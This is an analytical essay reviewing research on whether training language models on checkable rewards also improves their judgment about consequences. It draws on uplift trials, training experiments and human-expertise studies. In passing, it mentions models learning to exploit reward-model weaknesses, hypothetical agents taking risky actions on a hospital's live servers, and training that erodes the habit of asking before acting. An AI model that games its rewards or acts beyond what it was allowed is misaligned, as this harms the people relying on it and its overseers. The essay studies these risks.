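| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the one for cell culture came close (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it. People with access to the models also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish.

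This is weak evidence that the models didn't help. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and the researchers warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

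The trial also did not test verifiable-reward training, since it measured how much models helped people. Models that answered biology questions better than experts gave beginners little measurable help in the lab. This fits Wei's rule, because questions with an answer key are easy to check and laboratory work is not. But the beginners may simply not have known what to ask or how to recognize a bad answer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that some of what they needed was easier to learn by watching than by reading.

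The trial is more direct evidence of how slowly some tasks give feedback. To pass the cell culture task, a participant had to keep cells healthy through three rounds of growth, which takes days at least. In eight weeks, 153 people produced 153 results on the main measure, nine of them successes, whereas DeepSeek's verifier scored millions of attempts for R1-Zero. An automated laboratory could narrow that difference, but the cells would still need time to grow.

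The premise that dangerous skills are easy to check holds for skills a model can exercise entirely on a computer, and less well for those that require physical work, materials or other people. Harmless skills can be just as easy to check, so whether a skill is dangerous has little to do with how easy it is to check. The argument requires only that some dangerous skills can be checked while judgment mostly can't, and exploit writing alone is a serious example of such a skill.

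### Where Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from

By Anthropic's account, Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity ability came from its general skills rather than from rewards for successful attacks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a general-purpose model that turned out to be "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme giving selected organizations access to the model, attributes the ability to strong coding and reasoning skills. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these abilities, which emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

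The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) argues that Mythos Preview was probably the first model to get serious reinforcement learning on cyberattacks. It calls this almost the perfect task for RLVR, because there is plenty of open-source software to practise on and it is much easier to tell whether an attack worked than to devise one. The post also points to the model's scores, which rose hugely in cybersecurity, substantially in software engineering and less in most other areas. In the author's experience, a sudden jump in one ability usually comes from training aimed at it. Anthropic already had environments for testing its models' hacking skills, which it could have adapted for training.

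The author calls all this speculative and claims no inside information. The scores are also compatible with Anthropic's account. Writing exploits draws on many of the same skills as programming, and a modest improvement in each of several steps could make a long attack succeed far more often. If each of ten steps works 80% of the time, the whole attack works about 11% of the time; at 95% per step, it works about 60% of the time. Anthropic knows what it trained on, so its statement deserves more weight than an outsider's inference from scores. But "not explicitly trained" could still be true if the general coding tasks included some security work, and outsiders can't check.

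On either account, the ability came from training on checkable tasks. If the blog post is right, Mythos Preview is a straightforward example of Wei's rule. If Anthropic is right, a developer can produce a dangerous skill without writing a verifier for it, by training hard on a related skill, so leaving attacks out of the training would be a poor safeguard. Anthropic's account would also be an example of gains carrying over to an untrained task, but it would be weak evidence that they carry over to judgment, because exploit writing is much closer to programming than weighing consequences is.

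### When checking is harder than producing

John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking a solution isn't generally easier than producing one, despite the impression Wei's examples can leave. His example is a program that eventually halts instead of running forever. Such a program is easy to write, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it halts. Wentworth thinks people believe checking is easier because they have in mind problems whose solutions are easy to check, and for those problems it's true almost by definition.

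One commenter on the post replies that someone who asks for a program that halts, and gets one too convoluted to judge, can send it back. A verifier can do the same, for example by rewarding only programs that finish within a minute. It would reject some slow programs that do halt, but a model trained on it would still learn to write programs that halt. Another commenter mentions products of two primes, which are easy to make by multiplying but very hard to recognize when large. However, whoever made the number can provide the two primes, and then anyone can check it.

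Wentworth's argument limits Wei's rule but doesn't refute it, because the rule is about tasks that are easy to verify, and Wei himself gives examples of tasks that aren't. If anything, the replies show how training would favour the part of a task that can be checked. A developer who rewards only programs that are easy to check will get a model that writes programs of that kind.

One successful attack proves that software has a security flaw, but proving that the software is secure requires ruling out every attack. Judging whether an action will cause harm involves the same asymmetry. If a test crashes a hospital's server, the test was harmful, but a server that stays up for an hour doesn't prove that the test was harmless. An agent can show that it has factored a number by supplying two primes, but it can rarely supply comparable evidence that its plan will have no bad effects.

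A developer could still send back any plan that isn't obviously safe. In the hospital case, this would mean rewarding the agent only for tests on a copy of the system. That would teach caution, which is often good judgment, but it would also penalize the agent for a live test that was justified because building a copy would take too long.

### Theories that took decades to confirm

In another essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that experiments can take decades or centuries to settle which theory is better. He is responding to people who expect AI to be especially good at scientific breakthroughs because experiments can verify theories and AI does well wherever it can verify its work. The ancient Greek astronomer Aristarchus proposed that the Earth moves around the Sun. If it does, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Athenians rejected the idea because they saw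 no shift, and nobody measured one until 1838.

A quick check of predictive accuracy would also have favoured the wrong theory in 1543, when Copernicus published his Sun-centred system. It predicted the positions of the planets less accurately than Ptolemy's Earth-centred system, which astronomers had been correcting for centuries. A verifier can't simply reward a style of reasoning that worked before, either. In the 1840s astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unknown planet, and they found Neptune. They later explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit the same way and named the planet Vulcan, but it didn't exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit in 1915.

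Patel's examples undermine the claim that science as a whole is verifiable, but they don't contradict Wei's rule. Major theories lack fast checks, and early checks are noisy, so the rule predicts that AI will be slow to learn to produce such theories. Many smaller scientific tasks, such as fitting a model to data or proving a lemma, do have quick checks. The prediction about theories could fail if models trained on these smaller tasks became good at larger ones.

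The history also suggests that verifier's law doesn't apply to all learning. Astronomers made progress before 1838, and Patel credits them with a mixture of judgment and heuristics that nobody understands well enough to turn into a reward. People evidently acquired that judgment from scarce and ambiguous feedback, so fast checks can't be necessary for every kind of learner, though they are necessary for a method that needs millions of scored attempts.

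## Why late, noisy and unrepeatable outcomes teach little

The consequences of an action usually become known eventually, so a developer could in principle wait for them and use them as the reward. But this approach has four problems. The result may arrive late, and it may depend heavily on chance. It may be hard to trace to one decision among many, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. And nobody observes the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Each problem has its own remedies, and some are much easier to overcome than others.

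Suppose the hospital puts an agent in charge of security updates for a year. Installing an update takes the medication software offline for an hour. Delaying it avoids the interruption but leaves a known flaw that thieves might use. At the end of the year, the hospital judges the agent by whether anyone broke in.

### Delay

If each check takes 10 seconds, a developer running 1,000 checks at a time can grade 8.64 million attempts a day, while the hospital's agent produces one result a year.

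Delayed results slow reinforcement learning because it works in rounds. Each round's attempts normally come from the model that the previous round produced, so that training corrects the mistakes the model makes now. If each round had to wait a year for results, fifty rounds would take fifty years. A developer who started 1,000 new trials every day would still receive 1,000 results a day from the second year on, but those results would reflect the choices of a year-old model.

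The world also changes in the meantime. Thieves who exploited software flaws last year may have switched to stolen passwords. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) gives the example of a personnel manager who relies on a test that used to pick out good employees, unaware that the local university has lowered its admission standards and the strongest candidates have stopped applying. The paper calls a learning environment "kind" if the situations people learn from match the ones where they apply the lesson, apart from random error, and "wicked" if the two differ systematically.

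### Chance

Most hospitals that delay an update will avoid a break-in, and some that install every update promptly will still have one. One year's result is therefore weak evidence about whether the agent chose well.

Statisticians can calculate how many results a fair comparison needs. By the usual standard, it should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist (the significance level). If two options succeed at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of trials needed for each is roughly

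$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Detecting a rise in success from 20% to 50%, as when a model improves at some type of coding problem, takes about 36 trials per option. Detecting a fall in harm from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 per option, or 4,600 in total. The developer with the ten-second check could run all 4,600 trials within a minute, but an agent that made one such decision a week would need almost 90 years.

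The table shows how quickly the numbers grow as the harm becomes rarer.

| Harm falls from | To | Trials needed per option | Information in one result at the higher rate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 55 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 | 0.47 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 | 0.14 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 | 0.08 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 23,500 | 0.02 |

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. This is the most a yes-or-no result can carry on average. If one answer has a probability of only 1%, a result carries an average of 0.08 bits, because it is nearly always the expected one. About twelve such results carry as much information as a single coin toss.

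These figures don't translate directly into training time, because reinforcement learning can use evidence that is far too weak to be statistically significant. It adjusts the model slightly after every group of attempts and relies on the errors to cancel out.

GRPO handles rare, serious harms especially poorly because it rescales the rewards in every group to the same spread. Suppose an update takes one hour of a hospital's staff time. Putting it off takes no time in 99% of cases, but in the other 1% thieves get in and the hospital loses 1,000 hours. On average, putting it off uses 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 hours, ten times as much as updating.

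In a group of eight simulated attempts, where four install the update and four put it off, the chance that none of the latter four suffers a break-in is 0.99⁴, or about 96%. The rewards are then −1 for each attempt that installed the update and 0 for each that didn't. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so every attempt that installed the update gets an advantage of −1. In the rare group with one break-in, installing the update gets an advantage of only about +0.38, because dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the 1,000-hour loss to the same scale as the one-hour loss. On balance, training would teach the agent to put updates off. The simpler version of the algorithm, which only subtracts the mean, preserves the sizes of the losses and would favour installing the update, given enough groups for break-ins to show up.

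### Credit assignment

A year of maintenance may involve several hundred decisions. If thieves get in, GRPO penalizes every decision equally, and it may take a very large number of attempts to undo the penalty on the sensible ones.

For example, suppose the agent's habit of leaving passwords in configuration files raises the yearly chance of a break-in from 1% to 2%. Everything else that the agent, the staff and the thieves do also affects the result, which hides the difference. By the calculation above, a developer who knew only whether each year had a break-in would need about 2,300 hospital-years with the habit and another 2,300 without it to detect the difference.

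An investigator might need only one break-in to find the cause. If the server's logs show that the thief signed in with a password from one of those files, the investigator doesn't need to compare it with anything. A yes-or-no reward carries at most one bit, but the event itself may leave thousands of lines of evidence. RLVR in its basic form uses none of this evidence once the verifier has scored the outcome.

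Some methods use more of the information from a session. On-policy self-distillation, which Patel discusses on the Dwarkesh Podcast, compares two sets of predictions token by token instead of spreading one reward over the whole session. If the model is given the logs and interprets them correctly, this comparison can target the steps that mattered. But many failures leave no such logs, and the founders of a failed business may disagree for years about why it failed.

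### Missing counterfactuals

Suppose the agent installs every update at once and nobody breaks in. Thieves may have tried the flaw and found it closed, or none may have tried it at all. The hospital sees the same uneventful year either way. It learns that the updates took the software offline for several hours, but not whether they prevented a break-in. Ten more uneventful years would teach it little more.

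The personnel manager has this problem too. If the company hires only people with high test scores, the manager never finds out how the rejected applicants would have performed, and hiring more high scorers doesn't change that. Hogarth and colleagues point out that larger samples may not help when the mismatch is systematic. They also describe the "hot stove" effect, in which one bad experience makes people avoid an option, so they never discover that it is usually fine. An agent whose first update crashed a server might likewise learn to avoid updates.

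Hogarth's best-known example is a New York physician of the early 20th century who was famous for spotting typhoid before other symptoms appeared. He felt each patient's tongue before making his prediction. His predictions were invariably right because he was infecting the patients with his hands, so he learned the wrong lesson from plentiful, consistent feedback.

A resettable simulator removes much of this difficulty. GRPO can draw eight attempts from the same starting point and compare their outcomes. This works only if the attempts differ in the choice that matters. If all eight agents run a test on a live server and one server happens to crash, the algorithm discourages the unlucky attempt and reinforces the seven lucky ones. These updates cancel for the decision all eight share, which was to use the live server.

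Outside a simulator, there may be only one attempt. Its reward is then also the group's mean, so its advantage is always zero and GRPO learns nothing. PPO can learn from single attempts, but it relies on an additional model that has to learn from other outcomes. A randomized trial across many hospitals can supply the missing comparison on average. For security updates, this would mean leaving randomly chosen hospitals exposed to a known flaw, which few people would agree to.

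### How much less a reward teaches than text

Pretraining largely avoids these obstacles, because each prediction can be checked immediately against the next token of the text. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that for most of pretraining each token gives the model about 3 bits of new information. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a verdict that provides at most one bit, and an agent working on a long software task may write a million.

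Ord concludes that the move to reinforcement learning has reduced the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. This range is very rough. Comparing three bits per token with one bit per 10,000 tokens or one bit per million tokens gives ratios of 30,000 and 3 million.

Ord cautions that these figures are ceilings, and a model may learn less from either kind of training. He also notes that a reward that gives credit for partial success can carry more than one bit, and that knowing whether a solution works is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Reasoning models have clearly learned a great deal from their few bits. Ord guesses that reinforcement learning still produces deep ability in the areas it targets, and that the shortage of information will show up as a lack of breadth elsewhere.

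His estimate also assumes that developers can see the result as soon as the attempt ends, and that the model succeeds about half the time. The hospital's agent would get its result after a year's work, and if the chance of a break-in were 1%, that result would carry 0.08 bits of information.

Patel has argued that reinforcement learning extracts little information from each sample, but he now thinks this may be an advantage. In his view, the training changes only what is needed to get the outcome right, so the updates are sparse and overwrite less of what the model already knows.

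*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning preserves more of a model's earlier ability than supervised fine-tuning does. The researchers trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. Some versions learned by reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, and others by supervised fine-tuning. All were then tested on unrelated benchmarks. Scores on those benchmarks hardly changed as reinforcement learning improved the new skill, but the models trained by supervised fine-tuning lost a good deal of their earlier ability in reaching similar scores on the new task, most of all in mathematics.

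Patel seems to be right about the effect, but probably not about the cause. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the sparse updates to a low-precision number format that rounds very small changes away. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and the model performed just as well. Forgetting was instead predicted by KL divergence, which measured how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's. Reinforcement learning tends to keep this distance small because the model learns from its own attempts, to which it already gave a fairly high probability. In a small image-classification experiment, they also chose supervised fine-tuning examples that kept the distance as small as possible, and that model forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning provides a much richer signal, so a shortage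 of information can't be what protects old knowledge.

The researchers don't know whether the pattern holds for the largest models, and none of their benchmarks measured judgment itself. If it does hold, RLVR should leave a model with most of whatever sense of consequences it picked up in pretraining. That would be some reassurance that RLVR doesn't make judgment worse, but it gives no reason to expect judgment to keep up with the skills RLVR improves.

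### What human experts learn from poor feedback

Nobody practises medicine or politics a million times, yet some people develop good judgment in these fields. If the feedback they learn from is as poor as what an AI system would get, then poor feedback can't fully explain a lag in AI judgment.

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied people whose intuitions worked, such as fire crew commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. Skilled intuition requires reliable cues in the environment and prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus since the 1990s that decision-making expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

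Nurses in newborn intensive care units met those conditions, and some could recognize a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. Stock pickers don't meet them, because any reliable public cue about a share would already have changed its price. Kahneman and Klein also cite a review by James Shanteau, who found expertise among test pilots, chess masters and grain inspectors, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts.

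Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Auditors, for example, may handle accounts receivable well but do much worse with signs of fraud. Kahneman thinks this unevenness leads to overconfidence. Professionals get ample feedback on their short-term judgments and come to trust their own judgment, while the feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". They may feel just as sure of their long-term judgments without having learned much about the long term.

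In 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that experts' long-term forecasts about politics and economics were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that such forecasting is impossible because large historical developments are too complex to foresee.

Tetlock's later research suggests that the outlook is better for shorter forecasts. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made over three years in a tournament sponsored by the American intelligence community. The forecasters were overconfident by only about 3%. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a claim that the project's forecasters beat a prediction market of professional analysts with access to classified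 information by 25% to 30%. Moore and his colleagues point out that Tetlock's earlier experts had lacked timely, unambiguous feedback, as well as training, practice and incentives to be accurate. These results are compatible with Kahneman and Klein's view of long-term forecasts, because the tournament asked whether events would happen by a set date and ran in seasons of about nine months.

Feedback only partly explains the forecasters' success. In the tournaments described in *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), the organizers randomly assigned some forecasters to a training module that took less than an hour. It taught principles such as checking how often similar events had happened before. Over four tournaments, the trained forecasters' error scores were 6 to 11% lower than the control group's. Practice also helped, largely independently of the training.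 Moore and colleagues found that an hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year. Nobody could learn those principles in an hour from the outcomes of their own forecasts, but the module could teach them because other people had already worked them out.

At first, the nurses couldn't say how they recognized an infection. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. One of those researchers and another colleague confirmed the findings at a second hospital and created a course for new nurses. Fire commanders learned from more fires than they had attended. Kahneman and Klein suggest that they had probably imagined many others over years of thinking and talking about the work. Before acting, a commander would usually run through one plausible plan mentally to see whether it would work.

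Human judgment is therefore a weaker counterexample than it first appears. When researchers have found reliable judgment, people usually had decent feedback or had been taught lessons from other people's experience. Experience with very poor feedback often made people more confident but no more accurate. Still, people plainly learn more from a case than whether it succeeded or failed, because they can ask why it turned out as it did. A learner that can use explanations needs far fewer outcomes than one that receives only a verdict of pass or fail.

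A language model can learn from explanations too, because its pretraining text includes accident reports, textbooks and memoirs in which people have already worked out what caused what. Machines can also practice in simulation. Patel mentions EfficientZero, a game-playing system that simulates dozens of games for every step it takes in the real one. He thinks it would probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game if both had two hours to play. But a hospital is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

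Machines even have an advantage over people when outcomes are noisy, provided there are enough outcomes to learn from. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgments with those of simple formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Formulas can pick up weak cues that people miss, and they apply them consistently. Lenders, for example, have largely replaced loan officers' judgment with algorithms. A loan may take years to go bad, and bad luck often plays a part, but lenders have the outcomes of many similar loans on record.

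Those records get around delay and chance, but they don't show what would have happened if the decision had gone the other way. A lender, for example, never sees whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The records also don't help with decisions that have few precedents. The hospital may be the only one running this version of the software with these changes, in which case an algorithm has no similar cases from which to learn whether to install the update tonight.

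## Whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to judgment

Judgment might improve as a by-product of training on tasks that a program can check, even if nobody can reward it directly. A person who learns to check proofs carefully may also read contracts more carefully. In 2025 and 2026, several groups looked for this effect in language models, mostly by training a model on mathematics and testing it on something else.

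None of their tests measures judgment as a whole. In the closest ones, a model has to plan a series of actions, estimate how long everyday events last, follow detailed instructions or answer an open-ended request. A model could do well on all of these and still run a risky test on a hospital's live server. But if training on mathematics didn't improve even these abilities, it would be hard to believe it improved judgment.

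### Changing only the prompts or only the reward

Most comparisons between RLVR and RLHF change the prompts and the reward together, as DeepSeek did between the training stages of R1. Yin and colleagues varied them separately. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, many times with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts per run. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions (mostly about science and engineering) or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier with an answer key or from a reward model without access to the key.

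The table gives the main results in percent. MATH500 consists of 500 competition problems, and HumanEval of short programming tasks. In Arena-Hard, as in AlpacaEval, a judge model compares the answers with those of another model, here an old version of GPT-4.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
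| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

How the model was trained made little difference to its results in mathematics and code. The model trained on chat requests solved 79.2% of the mathematics problems, compared with 79.8% for the model trained on mathematics. Training with the verifier gave a small lead only on the harder AIME problems (14.3% against 11.7%).

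For open-ended requests, both the prompts and the reward mattered a great deal. Switching from the verifier to the reward model added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval when the prompts were web questions, but only 4.4 when they were mathematics problems, probably because a reward model has little basis for ranking one correct solution to a competition problem above another. More checkable data didn't help. General-Reasoner, an existing model trained with the same verifier on 46 times as many web questions, scored 30.3.

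The result supports the premise that gains carry over weakly, but less strongly than the contrast between 29.9 and 61.2 suggests, because a lot still carried over. The untrained model scored 4.3, so training with a program that checked only final answers to mathematics problems produced 45% of the improvement that training with a reward model and chat requests did. On Arena-Hard, it produced 71%.

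Part of the gain may be fairly trivial, because almost any reward for correct answers will teach a base model to answer a request instead of merely continuing it. Training with the reward model on only 1,000 chat prompts brought the AlpacaEval score to 34.8, so the first thirty points seem to come easily. But learning to answer can't be the whole explanation, because supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 chat examples also teaches a model to answer, and it left the score at 2.6.

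The gap between the two rewards looks robust. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 35.6 when trained with verifiable rewards and 63.6 when trained with the reward model. When Yin and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash as a stricter judge, its scores fell to 8.9 and 21.9, but the order stayed the same. Training with the reward model also produced longer answers, which judges often like, but the reward model still led by 77.0 to 62.8 on a version of Arena-Hard that discounts length and formatting.

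It is less clear what the gap means for judgment. These were small models that answered in a single exchange, without long reasoning or taking actions. AlpacaEval measures which answer a judge prefers, not how well the answer predicts what will happen. A judge could easily prefer a polite, thorough plan that would crash the server. (Reward models have the same weakness, and models learn to exploit it.) The experiment shows that gains from a verifier can carry over for a while and then level off, even with much more data. The argument about judgment depends on the same being true of weighing consequences, which Yin and colleagues didn't test.

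### Two studies with the same problems and different results

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first tested more than 20 open models that other developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that did well at mathematics had not improved in other areas. Those that had improved were mainly trained by reinforcement learning, while models trained to imitate worked solutions had often got worse at ordinary tasks.

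Those models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model on about 47,000 mathematics problems. The first copy learned by imitating correct solutions from a larger model, and the second by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The first copy's score for following instructions fell from 69.2 to 42.3, while the second's went from 69.2 to 70.0.

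In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) later used the same base model and collection of problems. They also trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned Google model. The table gives the scores before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone.

| Test | What it measures | Qwen (Huan) | Qwen (Cheng) | Gemma (Cheng) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 60.4 → 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
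| ACPBench | Reasoning about actions and plans | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 → 74.0 | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| IFEval | Following detailed instructions | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| HaluEval | Spotting false claims in an answer | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

ACPBench and MC-TACO come closest to testing foresight, since they involve working out what an action leads to and how events unfold. Both groups found that training Qwen on mathematics improved its results on both by a good margin. That is the best evidence here that some part of judgment can improve as a by-product. But Gemma got worse at both, while its mathematics score improved by only 2 points.

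Qwen improved slightly on instructions and false claims in one study and got clearly worse in the other. Differences in test procedure must explain some of this, because the same untrained model scored 10.7 and 54.3 in the two studies on ACPBench, a planning test, while the trained versions scored within a point of each other. Training improved planning by either 55 points or 12, depending on which starting score is right.

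This also affects Huan and colleagues' summary measure, the Transferability Index, which divides a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain in mathematics. A positive index means that some of the improvement carried over. Relative gains get very large when the starting score is small. The ACPBench score rose to about six times its starting value, and this one test contributed roughly 87% of the relative gain on the four non-mathematical reasoning tests. The index for those tests was +79.6%, but it would have been far lower with the ACPBench starting score that Cheng and colleagues measured.

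Cheng and colleagues give an example of the losses on HaluEval. The model was given a text saying that *Arthur's Magazine* appeared in the 1840s and had to judge a claim that *First for Women* came first. The untrained Qwen rejected the claim, but the one trained on mathematics accepted it. In another case, the model had to request five facts about axolotls from a software tool. The untrained model made one correct request. The trained one made the same request, but then generated further conversation and repeated the request, which made its answer wrong. Two examples prove little, but a model trained only on tasks that reward reaching an answer could plausibly lose the ability to stop at the right point.

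A version of Qwen trained on mathematics plus 5,000 coding problems improved further on planning, to 72.1, and on common sense about time, to 71.7, but its score for following instructions dropped to 56.7. In this case, training on a broader range of checkable tasks increased both the gains and the losses.

### Which strategies survive training

Cheng and colleagues explain this mix of gains and losses with a simple mathematical model. They treat a response as choosing a strategy and then trying to carry it out. The base model is already more likely to choose some strategies than others. Reinforcement learning makes it more likely to choose the strategies that earn rewards on the training tasks, and this change carries over to a new task to the extent that the new task resembles the training tasks.

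Let *M* be the set of strategies that work on the new task. Let *S* be the set of strategies with the most support from training, where a strategy gets support from every training task on which it works, weighted by how similar that task is to the new one. If π₀ stands for the base model's probabilities on the new task, the trained model's chance of choosing a strategy that works is

$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(M)=\frac{\pi_0(S\cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

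In words, training eliminates every strategy outside *S* and leaves the base model's relative preferences among the rest unchanged.

Suppose a base model, given a job like the one at the hospital, proceeds immediately with probability 0.5, checks the consequences first with probability 0.3 and asks someone first with probability 0.2. It is then trained on coding exercises. Proceeding immediately and checking first both lead to code that passes the tests, but asking never does, because there is nobody to answer. After training, the model proceeds immediately with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, checks first with probability 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and never asks.

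| What the new job requires | Chance of success before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Either pushing on or checking | 0.8 | 1 |
| Checking | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Either checking or asking | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Asking | 0.2 | 0 |

These invented numbers illustrate how one round of training can help with some jobs and hurt with others. In the third row, training makes the model more likely to check the consequences but less likely to do the job acceptably, because it loses more by no longer asking than it gains by checking.

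The formula is also very sensitive to small differences in the training tasks. Suppose there are 100 of them, all equally similar to the new job. If pushing on works on all 100 but checking runs out of time on five, pushing on has the most support and is the only strategy left, so the chance of success in the third row is 0. If instead checking works on all 100 and pushing on fails on five, checking is the only strategy left and the model succeeds every time. The result could therefore depend on whether carelessness causes failure on just a few training tasks.

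Real training wouldn't be this extreme. The formula describes the limit after unlimited training, with a tiny but nonzero KL penalty. With no penalty, as in several published recipes, the model collapses onto whichever working strategy it initially used most. That strategy would be pushing on, if the model starts with the same tendencies on the training tasks. Cheng and colleagues also assume that the training tasks have nothing in common and that the list of possible strategies is fixed. For my numbers, I also assume that a suitable strategy always succeeds.

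The theory fits the results in the table only loosely. Nobody can say in advance which strategies a given set of tasks supports, so Cheng and colleagues mostly use it to interpret results they already had. Better evidence comes from their comparison of how Qwen solved problems before and after training. They took 240 questions in mathematics, science and coding, drew 16 answers to each question from both versions, and had another language model group the answers by method.

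The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding question, eight of the base model's answers used a binary search, six compared every pair of numbers and two sorted the positions. After training, all 16 used the binary search. The theory predicts this narrowing, which is an improvement on this question. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that didn't appear among the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these methods may have been too rare to appear in 16 attempts, but training may also do more than select among methods the base model already uses.

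Methods for solving coding problems are very different from habits such as asking permission. But if the same mechanism applies to both, practice on checkable tasks could make a model less cautious without penalizing caution, just by rewarding other behavior more reliably.

### Judgment already present from pretraining

One argument for carry-over is that a base model's training text already includes a great deal about consequences, from accident inquiries and court decisions to medical ethics and advice columns. The model may contain the information that a live hospital server is a bad place for an experiment, and go wrong only because it acts without using it. Reasoning models write a good deal before they act, which gives them more chances to use what they learned. If so, developers only have to train models to apply judgment they already have, which should take far less feedback than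 teaching it from scratch.

Training on chat requests seems to improve a model's mathematics mainly by bringing out ability it already has. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, training with 1,000 chat requests and a reward model raised the MATH500 score from 71.6 to 76.4, and another 4,000 requests added less than 3 points. So few requests can't have taught the model much mathematics, which means most of the ability must have been there already.

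Repeated sampling gives similar evidence. Cheng and colleagues had the base Qwen model attempt each of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME 1,024 times. It succeeded in 16% of attempts but solved 27 of the problems at least once. Training on mathematics doubled the success rate to 33%, while the number of problems solved at least once fell to 25. (The base model had solved one of the two lost problems three times and the other once, so the drop may be chance.) Training made the model much more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. The pattern didn't hold on a task called BoxNet, where the success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share of problems solved at least once also rose, from 34% to 51%.

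Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, provide a hint about which abilities are easy to draw out. They trained each copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 problems in either mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Mathematics scores rose by 18 to 26 points whichever subject the model practised. Logic scores depended much more on which subject it practised. Training on the logic problems, which involved islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, raised the logic score from 21% to 98%, while training on the other subjects raised it only to between 26% and 33%.

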